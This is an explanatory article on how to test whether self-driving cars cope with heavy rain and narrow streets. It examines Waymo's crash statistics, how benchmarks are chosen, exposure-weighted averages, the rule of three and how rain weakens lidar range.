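# Self-driving cars in heavy rain and on narrow streets: how to test whether they can cope

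## What a self-driving car does and what a claim of competence must specify

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that steers, accelerates, brakes and signals without a human driver, within limits set by its developer. Several companies now sell rides in these cars, mostly as taxis ("robotaxis"), in American and Chinese cities. A car with a good record on wide roads in clear weather may not cope with a downpour, or with a street so narrow that when two vehicles meet, one has to reverse. Tests can help show whether it can, provided that the claim being tested is specific enough to be proved wrong.

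Engineers call the part that does the driving an automated driving system. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* quotes a United Nations regulation that defines it as "the collective hardware and software capable of continuously performing the entire Dynamic Driving Task". ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, reproduces the industry's definition of that task: "all of the real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate a vehicle" in traffic. The task does not include choosing the destination or route. This exclusion matters because a company can avoid trouble on narrow lanes by routing its cars around them, and a fleet that never enters a lane has no record of driving there.

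### From sensing to control

Chan (2026), in *Self-driving taxis hit London*, described a demonstration ride in a Ford Mustang Mach-E running software from the British company Wayve. On a three-mile loop in North London, the car held 19 miles per hour along an open stretch. Elsewhere, it braked hard enough to jolt the passengers when a traffic light changed as it approached. This ordinary scene, with an imagined cyclist ahead close to the kerb, can illustrate each step of what a self-driving car does.

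A self-driving car must first sense its surroundings. Cameras record colour and fine detail, so they can distinguish a red light from a green one. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, which gives a three-dimensional outline of a cyclist or a kerb. Radar uses the echoes of radio waves to measure how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching or receding. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, lists all three on its cars, while the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, relies on camera-based vision, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026).

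Software then turns the readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a red light 30 metres ahead, a cyclist at 12 metres and a parked van beyond her. This step is called perception. The next step, prediction, estimates what each object is likely to do. The cyclist will probably ride straight on, but she may swing out around the van. Planning generates possible paths and speeds for the car, rejects those that would hit the cyclist on any likely course or cross the stop line on red, and picks one of the rest. Control converts the chosen path into a steering angle and brake pressure, and corrects them as the car drifts from the path. The cycle repeats many times a second.

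Errors in one stage of this chain carry through to the later stages. At 19 miles per hour the car covers about 8.5 metres every second, so if perception registers the cyclist half a second late, the car travels about four metres further before it starts to brake. Heavy rain causes most of its problems at the two ends of the chain, by degrading the sensor readings and reducing the tyre grip that control depends on. Narrow streets cause problems in the middle, in prediction and planning. Even if the sensors measure an oncoming van perfectly on a clear day, the car may get stuck because the software mispredicted what the van's driver would do, or because none of its candidate paths involved reversing.

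Not every system has separate parts for these jobs. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, told Chan that his company trains an AI on millions of hours of driving data instead of using high-definition maps and hand-coded rules for each scenario. Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" that learns from video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Such a system may have no distinct prediction module for a tester to inspect, but it must still do the same jobs, and a tester can still build a scene in which only one of them is hard.

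### Who helps the car, and what it does when nobody can

Many cars that appear to drive themselves only assist a human driver. The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering body, and runs up to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, which count as driver assistance, the car steers, controls its speed or does both, while a human watches the road throughout and must be ready to step in at any moment. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task. A Level 3 system may still ask a person to take over, and an earlier edition of the standard, SAE International (2016), allows that person at least several seconds to respond. A Level 4 system has to manage without anyone, but only under stated conditions,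 and a Level 5 system has to do so without that restriction.

Driver assistance is far more common than self-driving. By July 2026, 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 functions, according to an official quoted in Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*. When one of these cars gets through a storm, the outcome alone does not show how much the driver and the software each contributed.

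The same problem arises with a safety driver, a trained person who sits in the car, watches the system and takes control when needed. Each time the driver takes control is called a takeover. In London, the safety driver in a Wayve taxi must hold a private hire licence, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

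Remote assistance is help from a person at a distance. Companies differ in how much help they provide, so it is worth asking about. Motional's chief executive said in CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas* that the company's remote staff never drive the vehicles but can give guidance, such as telling a car to avoid a road.

A driverless car that cannot continue, because a sensor has failed or the weather has passed the system's limit, has to bring itself to a safe stop. It pulls over if there is room and stops in its lane if there is not. SAE calls the resulting state a minimal risk condition. A May 2026 proposal to amend the UN text, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" seems the better word, because the risk is not minimal when a car is standing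 in a live lane. Stopping also does not help much on a one-lane street, where two cars that halt nose to nose avoid a crash but block the road.

### The stated limits, and where services run now

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developer designs it to drive. Under the draft UN regulation, a manufacturer must describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer could describe the weather simply as "rain" or give a figure in millimetres per hour, but only the figure gives a tester a specific condition to test.

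A service area on a map is only the geographic part of a design domain, and companies draw it for commercial as well as technical reasons. Motional's covers the Las Vegas Strip, downtown and shopping districts, but not highways or the airport. In a Reuters report carried by CNA, its chief executive attributed the choice to where riders are. Wayve (2026) offers rides anywhere in London except airports, but with a safety driver in every car.

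As of early December 2026, Waymo runs the largest American driverless taxi service. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* reports over 500,000 paid driverless trips a week in 15 cities. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market but continued on city streets. Tesla opened a service in Austin on 3 September with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Motional began driverless rides on 2 December with fewer than a dozen vehicles.

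The largest operator in China is Apollo Go, owned by the technology company Baidu. According to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem*, it is commonplace in Beijing's Yizhuang district for passengers to ride with the driver's seat empty.

London is at an earlier stage. Fifteen Wayve cars, all with safety drivers, began carrying Uber passengers on 3 September 2026, while Waymo and Baidu tested without passengers, The Irish Times reported. In November the Wayve cars still had safety drivers, and Baidu was testing about 24 vehicles in the borough of Brent, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*. Waymo had hoped to open a full London service by September but lacks the permit, and Auto Express does not expect a launch before 2027 (*Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*).

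### Making a claim testable

In the week of the London launch, a Bloomberg journalist took a Wayve taxi on a wet morning. According to Popa, she described autonomous rides with hands still hovering over the steering wheel. A Wayve car has therefore driven in London in the wet, but whether it "can drive in rain" is still open, because that claim omits nearly all the details needed to test it.

A claim that a self-driving car can cope with rain must specify how hard it was raining. Drizzle may fall at less than a millimetre per hour and a cloudburst at more than fifty, and a car that can drive in drizzle may be unable to drive in a cloudburst. The claim must also specify the type of road and the speed. California's regulator let Waymo's cars stay on city streets but took them off freeways. At higher speeds, a car needs more distance to stop, so it must detect hazards earlier.

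A claim of competence must also specify the manoeuvre. In the wet, following a lane is easier than turning across oncoming traffic, and a car that drives forwards well may never have had to reverse to let another vehicle pass. In a New York Times article reprinted by The Irish Times, a London cab driver described two autonomous cars that came face to face on a one-lane road and stayed there until their safety drivers took over.

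Software also changes, and a new release can improve one behaviour while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway service in July. The November ban followed, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* concludes that any fixes the company made had apparently not fully solved the problem.

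A claim must also state what human help it allows and which human driver the car has to match. The UN regulation requires cars to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News (2026) reported. The January draft said "competent and careful", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Waymo's headline figure of 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes compares its cars with an average human driver in its American cities. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it an easier standard to beat. It is also an American average, and the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that safety results from US cities would necessarily carry over to London's roads.

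On its London page, Waymo promises an accurate all-round view out to 300 metres, "day or night, rain or shine", from a system "designed to navigate London's unique streets". The promise about rain covers only what the sensors detect, which is the first step in driving. Waymo doesn't specify the rainfall intensity at which the 300 metres should hold, or name any street or manoeuvre, so it is hard to think of a test result that would contradict either promise. The table below rewrites each promise as a claim that a car could fail to meet. Its figures are illustrations, and neither Waymo nor any regulator has adopted them.

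| What the claim must state | "Rain or shine", rewritten | "London's unique streets", rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall intensity | 10 to 20 mm per hour at a gauge beside the test road | None; dry road |
| Road type | Two-way city street with street lighting and no standing water | Two-way residential street with parked cars on both sides and room for one moving vehicle; a meeting gap (a stretch wide enough for two vehicles to pass) within 40 metres behind the car |
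| Speed | Up to 30 mph | Up to 20 mph forwards and 5 mph in reverse |
| Manoeuvre | Stop for a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars | Reverse into the meeting gap, let an oncoming van pass, drive on |
| Software version | One numbered release, with no updates during the test | One numbered release, with no updates during the test |
| Human help allowed | No takeover and no remote assistance | No takeover and no remote assistance |
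| Standard of comparison | Hits the pedestrian dummy no more often than competent and careful drivers do on the same course in the same rain | Touches nothing, and clears the street in the time that nine in ten such drivers need |

When the claims take this form, people who disagree about the car can still agree on what happened. If the safety driver takes the wheel when rain is falling at 12 millimetres per hour, the car has failed the rain claim on that run, even if the rest of the drive was smooth. If a remote operator tells the car to back up, it has failed the street claim, though the company might reasonably make a weaker claim that allows one remote instruction per meeting.

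A car that passes at 20 millimetres of rain per hour has not shown that it can cope with 30, and its developer should state what it does at that rate. "Above 20 millimetres per hour the car finishes no trips and parks clear of traffic within two minutes" is an acceptable claim that a tester can check. Passing the tests in both columns also does not show that a car can handle rain and narrow streets together. It could still fail to reverse down a wet lane at night with water on its rear camera, so a company that wants credit for that has to claim it and test it separately.

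## Checking what the existing driving record shows

Driverless fleets in the United States have covered hundreds of millions of miles, and researchers have compared their crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars do far better in these comparisons. Whether that record is evidence about heavy rain or narrow streets depends on how much of the driving took place in those conditions and whether anyone counted it separately.

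### The published comparisons

Waymo has by far the largest published record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark, the rate at which human drivers crash in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways.

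| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The 95% figure in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) comes from the last row. It is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark.

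To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers divide the crashes that police recorded in each county by the miles that people drove there. They raise the injury figure because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. They also give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, using a method from Chen, Scanlon and colleagues' *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024). All five of the paper's authors work for Waymo, but the company counts its own crashes from reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

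The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has made a comparison of its own. For the institute, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written accounts of crashes that companies had reported from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report scrapes that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers asked of each crash whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Sixty-four driverless Waymo crashes passed that test, or might have, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 per cent lower. (Teoh and Kidd are not complete outsiders, since they wrote a checklist for such studies together with several Waymo researchers.)

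The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and concentrates on the districts where its cars work, whereas Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's own injury crash rate in the city is 0.67 per million miles, which is a tenth of its own benchmark and about half of Teoh and colleagues'.

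Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the institute's study, 31 had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo responds that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, and a reason to trust the airbag row of the table more than the injury row.

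Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property-damage claims were 88 per cent lower and bodily-injury claims 92 per cent lower than for the general driving population.

Other companies publish too little mileage data to calculate comparable crash rates. Jang instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But the mix of types cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do, and about four in five of the driverless crashes Jang studied were Waymo's. None of this work supports a claim about the crash rate of Tesla, Baidu or Motional.

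### Weather, road width and manoeuvre

None of these comparisons includes a crash rate for rain. Waymo takes its human data from the counties where it operates, so its cars and the human drivers share a local climate, but it makes no separate adjustment for weather. The main obstacle is that the human mileage figures it uses are annual averages, which nobody can split into wet and dry hours.

The closest evidence comes from Teoh and colleagues, who found that two of the 64 Waymo crashes they studied (3.1 per cent) happened on wet roads, against 4.9 per cent of crashes of human-driven cars. They warn that these shares are not crash rates, because they had no data on mileage by road condition.

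The comparison depends heavily on the missing wet-road mileage. If people and Waymo's cars both did 5 per cent of their miles on wet roads, Waymo's wet-road rate would be 0.8 crashes per million miles and the human rate 4.0, so Waymo's would be 80 per cent lower. If the human share stayed at 5 per cent but Waymo's was only 1 per cent, both rates would be 4.0. A share that low is conceivable, since more than half of the Waymo miles in that study were in Phoenix, a desert city. The wet-road category is also much broader than heavy rain, because a road can stay wet for hours after a drizzle.

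None of the comparisons includes road width, and manoeuvres appear only as crash types. Waymo counts backing as one of its eleven types, but its chart of injury crashes has no separate row for it. Teoh and colleagues found a single Waymo backing crash and estimated Waymo's rate at 0.38 times the human rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 2.69. The data are therefore consistent with a rate anywhere from one-twentieth of the human rate to nearly three times it.

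A tow does not show that a driverless car's crash was severe, because operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. This distorts Jang's comparison of serious crashes, in which backing seems to make up ten times as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers. Once Jang stops counting tows of the driverless car, no backing crashes remain in the comparison.

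Crash statistics would miss most failures on narrow streets, because a standoff with oncoming traffic isn't recorded as a crash if the vehicles don't touch. To measure how often a car gets stuck, testers need to stage repeated encounters or use a log of every encounter the fleet has had in ordinary service.

### From a good average to competence in rain

Someone might still reason from the overall record to performance in a downpour. Laid out premise by premise, the argument is:

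1. Over its whole record, the fleet has crashed much less often than human drivers.
2. Either that record contains enough heavy rain for a weakness to have shown up, or the skills behind it carry over from clear weather to heavy rain.
3. The software now on the road is at least as good as the software that built the record.
4. So the fleet handles heavy rain at least as well as human drivers do.

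Waymo's low overall crash rate on city streets is well established. It is also reasonable to think that its skill carries over to other conditions. Cars in a fleet share their software, so a lesson from one storm can reach all of them in the next update. Part of Waymo's advantage probably comes from habits that do not depend on the weather, since a computer does not drink, text or fall asleep, and Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit. The advantage has also held up in very different cities, with a rate of injury crashes 71 per cent below the benchmark in Phoenix and 87 per cent below it in Atlanta, where it rains far more.

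Atlanta's crash record, though, is little help in judging how Waymo's cars handle heavy rain. They had about seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles there. If 1 per cent of those miles were in heavy rain, that is 86,000 miles. Even a fleet that had ten injury crashes per million miles in such rain would average fewer than one over that distance, so the Atlanta total would be much the same whether the cars drove well or badly in heavy rain.

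Research on learned systems gives some reason for doubt. A model that learns from examples tends to do best in conditions that its examples cover well, and heavy rain is scarce in driving data. *WaymoQA* (2025) is a set of questions about driving scenes for AI models to answer. Sunny scenes make up 52.7 per cent of it and light rain 5.6 per cent, and heavy rain is one of the conditions with few examples. The models did worse when the same scenes were shown in conditions such as rain, fog and darkness, but their ranking stayed broadly the same, so their skill partly carried over. These models only answer questions about driving, so the result is at best suggestive for a car.

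*Safe2Drive* (2026) comes closer to the task, with 100 simulated scenarios for two learned driving models, neither of them a commercial system. SimLingo, which uses only cameras, had a surge of lane violations and collisions with the road layout in stormy night scenes. LEAD, which uses radar and lidar, had no such surge, but it tended to hesitate and get stuck in moderate visibility. In these tests, bad weather changed which mistake was most common, which is evidence against the idea that rain makes a driving model slightly worse at everything.

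Crash records from real roads are similarly uneven. Jang cites an earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, who compared accidents of automated and human-driven vehicles under matched conditions. The automated vehicles did better in most conditions, but their accidents were 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent when turning. The study included driver-assistance cars along with self-driving ones, so its figures do not describe Waymo's fleet in 2026, but they show that vehicles can do better than human drivers in most conditions and still do much worse in a particular one.

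### How an average can hide a bad result

In a hypothetical city, a self-driving fleet has 0.5 crashes per million miles in clear weather and 10 in heavy rain, and drives 1 per cent of its miles in heavy rain. Human drivers there have 1 crash per million miles in clear weather and 2 in heavy rain.

| Condition | Share of miles | Fleet, crashes per million miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
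| Clear weather | 99% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Heavy rain | 1% | 10 | 2 |
| All miles | 100% | 0.595 | 1.01 |

Each figure in the bottom row is an average weighted by exposure, the amount of driving done under each condition. The fleet's average is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.595, and the human drivers' is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01. The company could truthfully advertise about 40 per cent fewer crashes, even though a passenger in heavy rain would face five times the crash rate of a human-driven car.

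The overall comparison also depends on the local climate. In a city where 10 per cent of miles are driven in heavy rain, the same fleet would average 1.45 crashes per million miles and human drivers 1.1, making the fleet about 30 per cent worse overall with no change to the cars. The two averages would be equal if about 6 per cent of miles were driven in heavy rain. This is one reason for caution when a company moves from dry cities to wet ones. Two dry cities, Phoenix and Los Angeles, account for almost three-fifths of Waymo's miles.

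Waymo's overall figures do not rule out such a pattern. Its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, over 271.3 million miles, comes to about 182 crashes. Suppose that 1 per cent of those miles were in heavy rain and that human drivers have twice their usual rate of injury crashes in such weather. Human drivers would then have had about 20 injury crashes on those 2.7 million miles. If Waymo's cars had five times as many, they would have had about 100 in heavy rain and about 80 on all the other miles. The total would still be 182, and the company could report 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

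The wet-road count makes this unlikely. In that scenario, more than half of Waymo's crashes would have happened in heavy rain. Teoh and colleagues, who studied an earlier and smaller part of the record, found that only 3.1 per cent happened on wet roads of any kind. Either Waymo's cars have a much lower crash rate in rain than the scenario assumes, or they had driven very little in rain.

### Storms that never enter the record

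A fleet can have few recorded miles in heavy rain because its operator pauses service before storms, while human drivers who stay on the road keep adding to their record. Statisticians call this a selection effect. If the invented fleet stopped driving in heavy rain, its overall rate would fall from 0.595 to 0.5, and its apparent advantage over human drivers would rise from about 40 to 50 per cent. Pausing would make passengers safer and may well be the right decision, but the rate would improve because the fleet drove less in the rain, so we couldn't use the improvement to judge how well the cars drive in it.

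The effect persists even if the company publishes a separate figure for rain. Suppose human drivers have 1.2 crashes per million miles in light rain and 2 in heavy rain, and drive half their rainy miles in each. Their average in rain is 1.6. A fleet that drives as well as they do in light rain and stays in the depot in heavy rain has a rate of 1.2, so it appears 25 per cent safer than human drivers in rain.

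Human drivers also choose which weather to drive in. *Weather-Related Crash Risk Forecasting* (2026) reviews studies in which rain raised crash rates, and others in which people cancelled or postponed trips in bad weather, although most still travel unless conditions make it very difficult. The people still driving in a cloudburst may therefore differ from the average driver, perhaps because they are more confident or have no choice.

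The remedy is to split both the crashes and the miles by condition, so that like is compared with like. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that a per-mile comparison is valid only if it accounts for operating conditions, geography and the operational design domain. Geography alone makes a large difference. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on ordinary streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston.

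Waymo has already done this kind of matching for time of day. In July 2026, Waymo (2026) described two studies that paired human crash records with detailed traffic counts. One of them, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, used traffic volumes from the data company Inrix to estimate when people drove in four counties. Human crash rates spiked between midnight and 3:59 a.m., especially at weekends, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026). A fleet that runs through the night should therefore be compared with a higher human crash rate, which is easier to beat, than a fleet that runs during office hours.

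The same approach should work for rain. A researcher could take hourly traffic volumes for each district, match them with the rainfall that gauges or weather radar recorded in that hour, and sort human miles into bands such as 0 to 2, 2 to 10, 10 to 20 and over 20 millimetres per hour. The researcher could then sort crashes into the same bands by time and place. The company can sort its own miles more precisely, because its cars record where they were at each moment. The main result is two crash rates for each band, one for the fleet and one for human drivers.

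As a single figure, the matched benchmark is the average of the human crash rates in all the bands, weighted by the fleet's share of miles in each. In the light-rain example, all of the fleet's miles are in the lighter band, so the benchmark drops from 1.6 to 1.2 and the false advantage disappears. The company should still list the heavy band and state that the fleet drove no miles in it. It should also publish the hours in which it held its cars back and the rainfall in those hours, so that readers can see which storms are missing from the record.

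This matching would be imperfect, because a rain gauge can miss a cloudburst a mile away and traffic estimates may be less reliable in a storm. But detecting a large difference does not require much precision. If the invented fleet logged one million miles in heavy rain, its expected number of crashes would be ten, compared with two for human drivers over the same distance, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce that difference.

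### How much a clean record can prove

A company might report that its cars have driven in heavy rain without a single crash. How reassuring this is depends on the number of miles. Suppose that crashes happen independently of each other at a constant rate of r per mile. The Poisson distribution, which Waymo also uses for its confidence intervals, then gives the probability of no crashes in n miles as e^(−rn). A high rate would make a clean record very unlikely, so the 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which the probability of a clean record falls to 5 per cent:

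e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a record of n miles with no events is consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with any rate up to about 3/n events per mile.

By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven about 170 million miles without a human driver. If we assume that 1 per cent of those miles, or 1.7 million, were in heavy rain and that none of them included a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate in heavy rain would be 3 divided by 1.7 million, or about 1.8 crashes per million miles. We make both assumptions only to work out the most that such a record could show.

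Whether an upper limit of 1.8 is reassuring depends on the kind of crash. It is less than half of Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes (3.77), slightly above the one for airbag crashes (1.61) and more than eight times the one for serious-injury crashes (0.21). So even 1.7 million miles without a crash could not rule out a serious-injury rate several times the human average. The larger total from June 2026 would lower the limit to 1.1, still about five times the serious-injury benchmark. These benchmarks are slightly too strict for driving in rain, because they cover all weather and human drivers crash more in rain.

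Waymo would also probably not have a clean record over 1.7 million miles, since at its average rate it would have about one injury crash in that distance. With one crash, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 2.8 per million miles.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by the American research institute RAND, asks in its subtitle how many miles of driving it would take to demonstrate reliability. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) still cites it. For rare outcomes, the number is very large. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse. If 1 per cent of its driving were in heavy rain, it would need 13.6 billion miles in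 total to show the same for those conditions, assuming the same human rate. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

### Many miles, few storms

The rule of three treats every mile as an independent trial, but miles driven in the same storm are not independent. If 200 cars each drive 50 miles through one storm, they log 10,000 miles with the same software, in similar rain, past the same drains. If no junction floods that evening, none of those miles tests what the car does at a flooded junction. Faults can also repeat across a fleet, whereas one person's bad habits do not spread to other drivers. For example, one shared weakness could plausibly explain why three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone before California's freeway ban.

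Suppose the 1.7 million miles came from 40 storms. In the extreme case, each storm either triggers a software fault or does not, and extra miles in the same storm add no information. The sample size is then 40. A clean record gives an upper limit of 3/40, so the fault could still appear in about one storm in 13.

Real data would be equivalent to between 40 and 1.7 million independent trials. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of miles by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of miles per storm and ρ is the correlation between two miles in the same storm. With 42,500 miles per storm, a correlation of 0.0001 cuts 1.7 million miles to the equivalent of about 324,000, which raises the upper limit from 1.8 to about 9 crashes per million miles. Nobody has published a value of ρ for a robotaxi fleet in rain, so a company that reports rain miles should also report the number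 of separate storms, the cities they occurred in and their intensity.

### When the software changes

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases because smaller samples would give less certain results. Pooling suits the company's aim of measuring how its fleet as a whole has affected road safety, but it is less suitable for judging the release on the road today.

The record is fairly recent. Waymo drove about 100 million of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly four million a week. At that pace, a software release in service for six weeks would cover about 23 million miles. If 1 per cent of those miles were in heavy rain, that would be 230,000 miles, and having no crashes over that distance would give an upper limit of 13 crashes per million miles. If those six weeks were dry, the release would have no record in heavy rain.

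Miles driven before a software update are still useful evidence, but how useful depends on what the update changed. If it only altered where the car picks up passengers, most of the evidence about rain still applies, but that may not be true if it retrained perception. This is harder to judge for an end-to-end network, because retraining can change the car's behaviour in situations the engineers didn't mean to affect.

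Waymo evaluates each new release before it goes into service. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023), a paper by Waymo researchers, discusses the statistics involved. For rain, a developer could replay recorded storms in simulation with the old and new releases, and compare when each detects a pedestrian and when it brakes. If the two behave alike, there is some reason to count the old rain miles towards the new release. If the new one brakes later, the old miles are poor evidence for it, however many there are.

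## What heavy rain does to sensors, road grip and stopping distance

The published record contains too few identifiable storms to show how self-driving cars cope in them, but the effects of rain on a car's equipment give some idea. Rain shortens the distance at which the sensors can detect a hazard and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. Most measurements of detection distance in rain come from single, stationary sensors, so they show what data a car's software receives in a storm but not how the software uses it.

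### Lidar

A lidar can register an object only if enough of its laser pulse comes back as an echo. Haider, Pigniczki and colleagues (2023), in *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect on the Performance*, give a formula for the power of that echo. With the constants for the laser and its optics gathered into C, and the beam hitting the target squarely, it reads:

P = C × ρ × e^(−2αR) / R²

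Here, ρ is the share of the light that the target reflects, R is its distance, and α is the extinction coefficient, the rate at which rain scatters or absorbs light. Even in dry air, the echo weakens with the square of the distance because light reflected off a surface spreads out on its way back. Rain adds the exponential term because each metre of rain removes the same fraction of the light that reaches it. The exponent contains a 2 because the pulse crosses the rain twice.

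Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, quote the formula α = 1.45 × r^0.64, where α is in decibels per kilometre and r is the rainfall intensity in millimetres per hour. It comes within 25 per cent of measured values. A loss of 3 decibels leaves about half the signal, and a loss of 10 leaves a tenth. At 25 millimetres per hour, α is 11.4 decibels per kilometre. The trip to a target 100 metres away and back is 0.2 kilometres, so the signal loses 2.3 decibels and the echo is 59 per cent as strong as in dry weather. If α were 25 per cent higher, the echo would be about half as strong as in dry weather, and if α were 25 per cent lower, about two-thirds.

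The same formulas show how much range the lidar loses in rain. The lidar used in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) can detect a surface of 10 per cent reflectivity at 220 metres. If the echo from that distance in clear air is the weakest it can register, its range in rain is the distance at which the echo from the same surface is equally weak.

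| Rainfall intensity | Echo left from a target at 100 m | Calculated range (220 m in clear air) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm per hour | 75% | 171 m |
| 25 mm per hour | 59% | 149 m |
| 50 mm per hour | 44% | 130 m |
| 100 mm per hour | 28% | 110 m |

These estimates assume a clean sensor and may be too pessimistic, since raindrops scatter much of the light forwards, where some of it still reaches the target. Drop size also matters. When Haider's team simulated rain with a textbook mix of drop sizes, the predicted loss was off by an average of 32 per cent, compared with 16 per cent when they used the drop sizes they had measured. Two storms with the same rainfall intensity can therefore weaken a lidar's echo by different amounts. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for artificial rain.

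A lidar that can still detect targets 110 metres away in a cloudburst has enough range for a city, but raindrops also send back echoes of their own. In Kilic and colleagues' model, the lidar keeps only the strongest echo from each pulse. If a drop's echo is stronger than the target's, the lidar records a false point at the drop and none on the target. If both echoes are too weak, it records nothing.

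A nearby drop can return a stronger echo than the target. Suppose a 4-millimetre drop is three metres from a lidar whose beam widens by 3 millimetres per metre. The beam is 9 millimetres across at that distance, so the drop intercepts about a fifth of it and reflects around 2 per cent of what it intercepts. By the model's formula, the drop's echo is more than 70 times as strong as the echo from a target of 10 per cent reflectivity at 100 metres. At ten metres, the same drop would give a weaker echo than the target. This is why false points gather close to the sensor.

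How often rain causes false returns depends heavily on the lidar model. Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, left three models running on a German airfield for six months and counted the beams that returned a point from empty air within 30 metres. A small roof kept most of the rain off the sensors. One model's false returns began to climb at about 3 millimetres of rain per hour and reached more than a fifth of its beams at 59 millimetres per hour. A second model's median never rose much above 0.15 per cent of beams.

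A lidar that produces many false returns can still detect objects at short range. Haider and colleagues tested the model that had produced so many of them on the airfield. In a Japanese rain hall, they placed a dark plate, which reflected only 3 per cent of the light, 20 metres from the sensor. The lidar still detected the plate reliably in rain of 98 millimetres per hour, although false returns and errors in measured distance increased with the rain. Distant objects are harder to detect, and *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* puts the probability of detecting them in heavy rain below 50 per cent.

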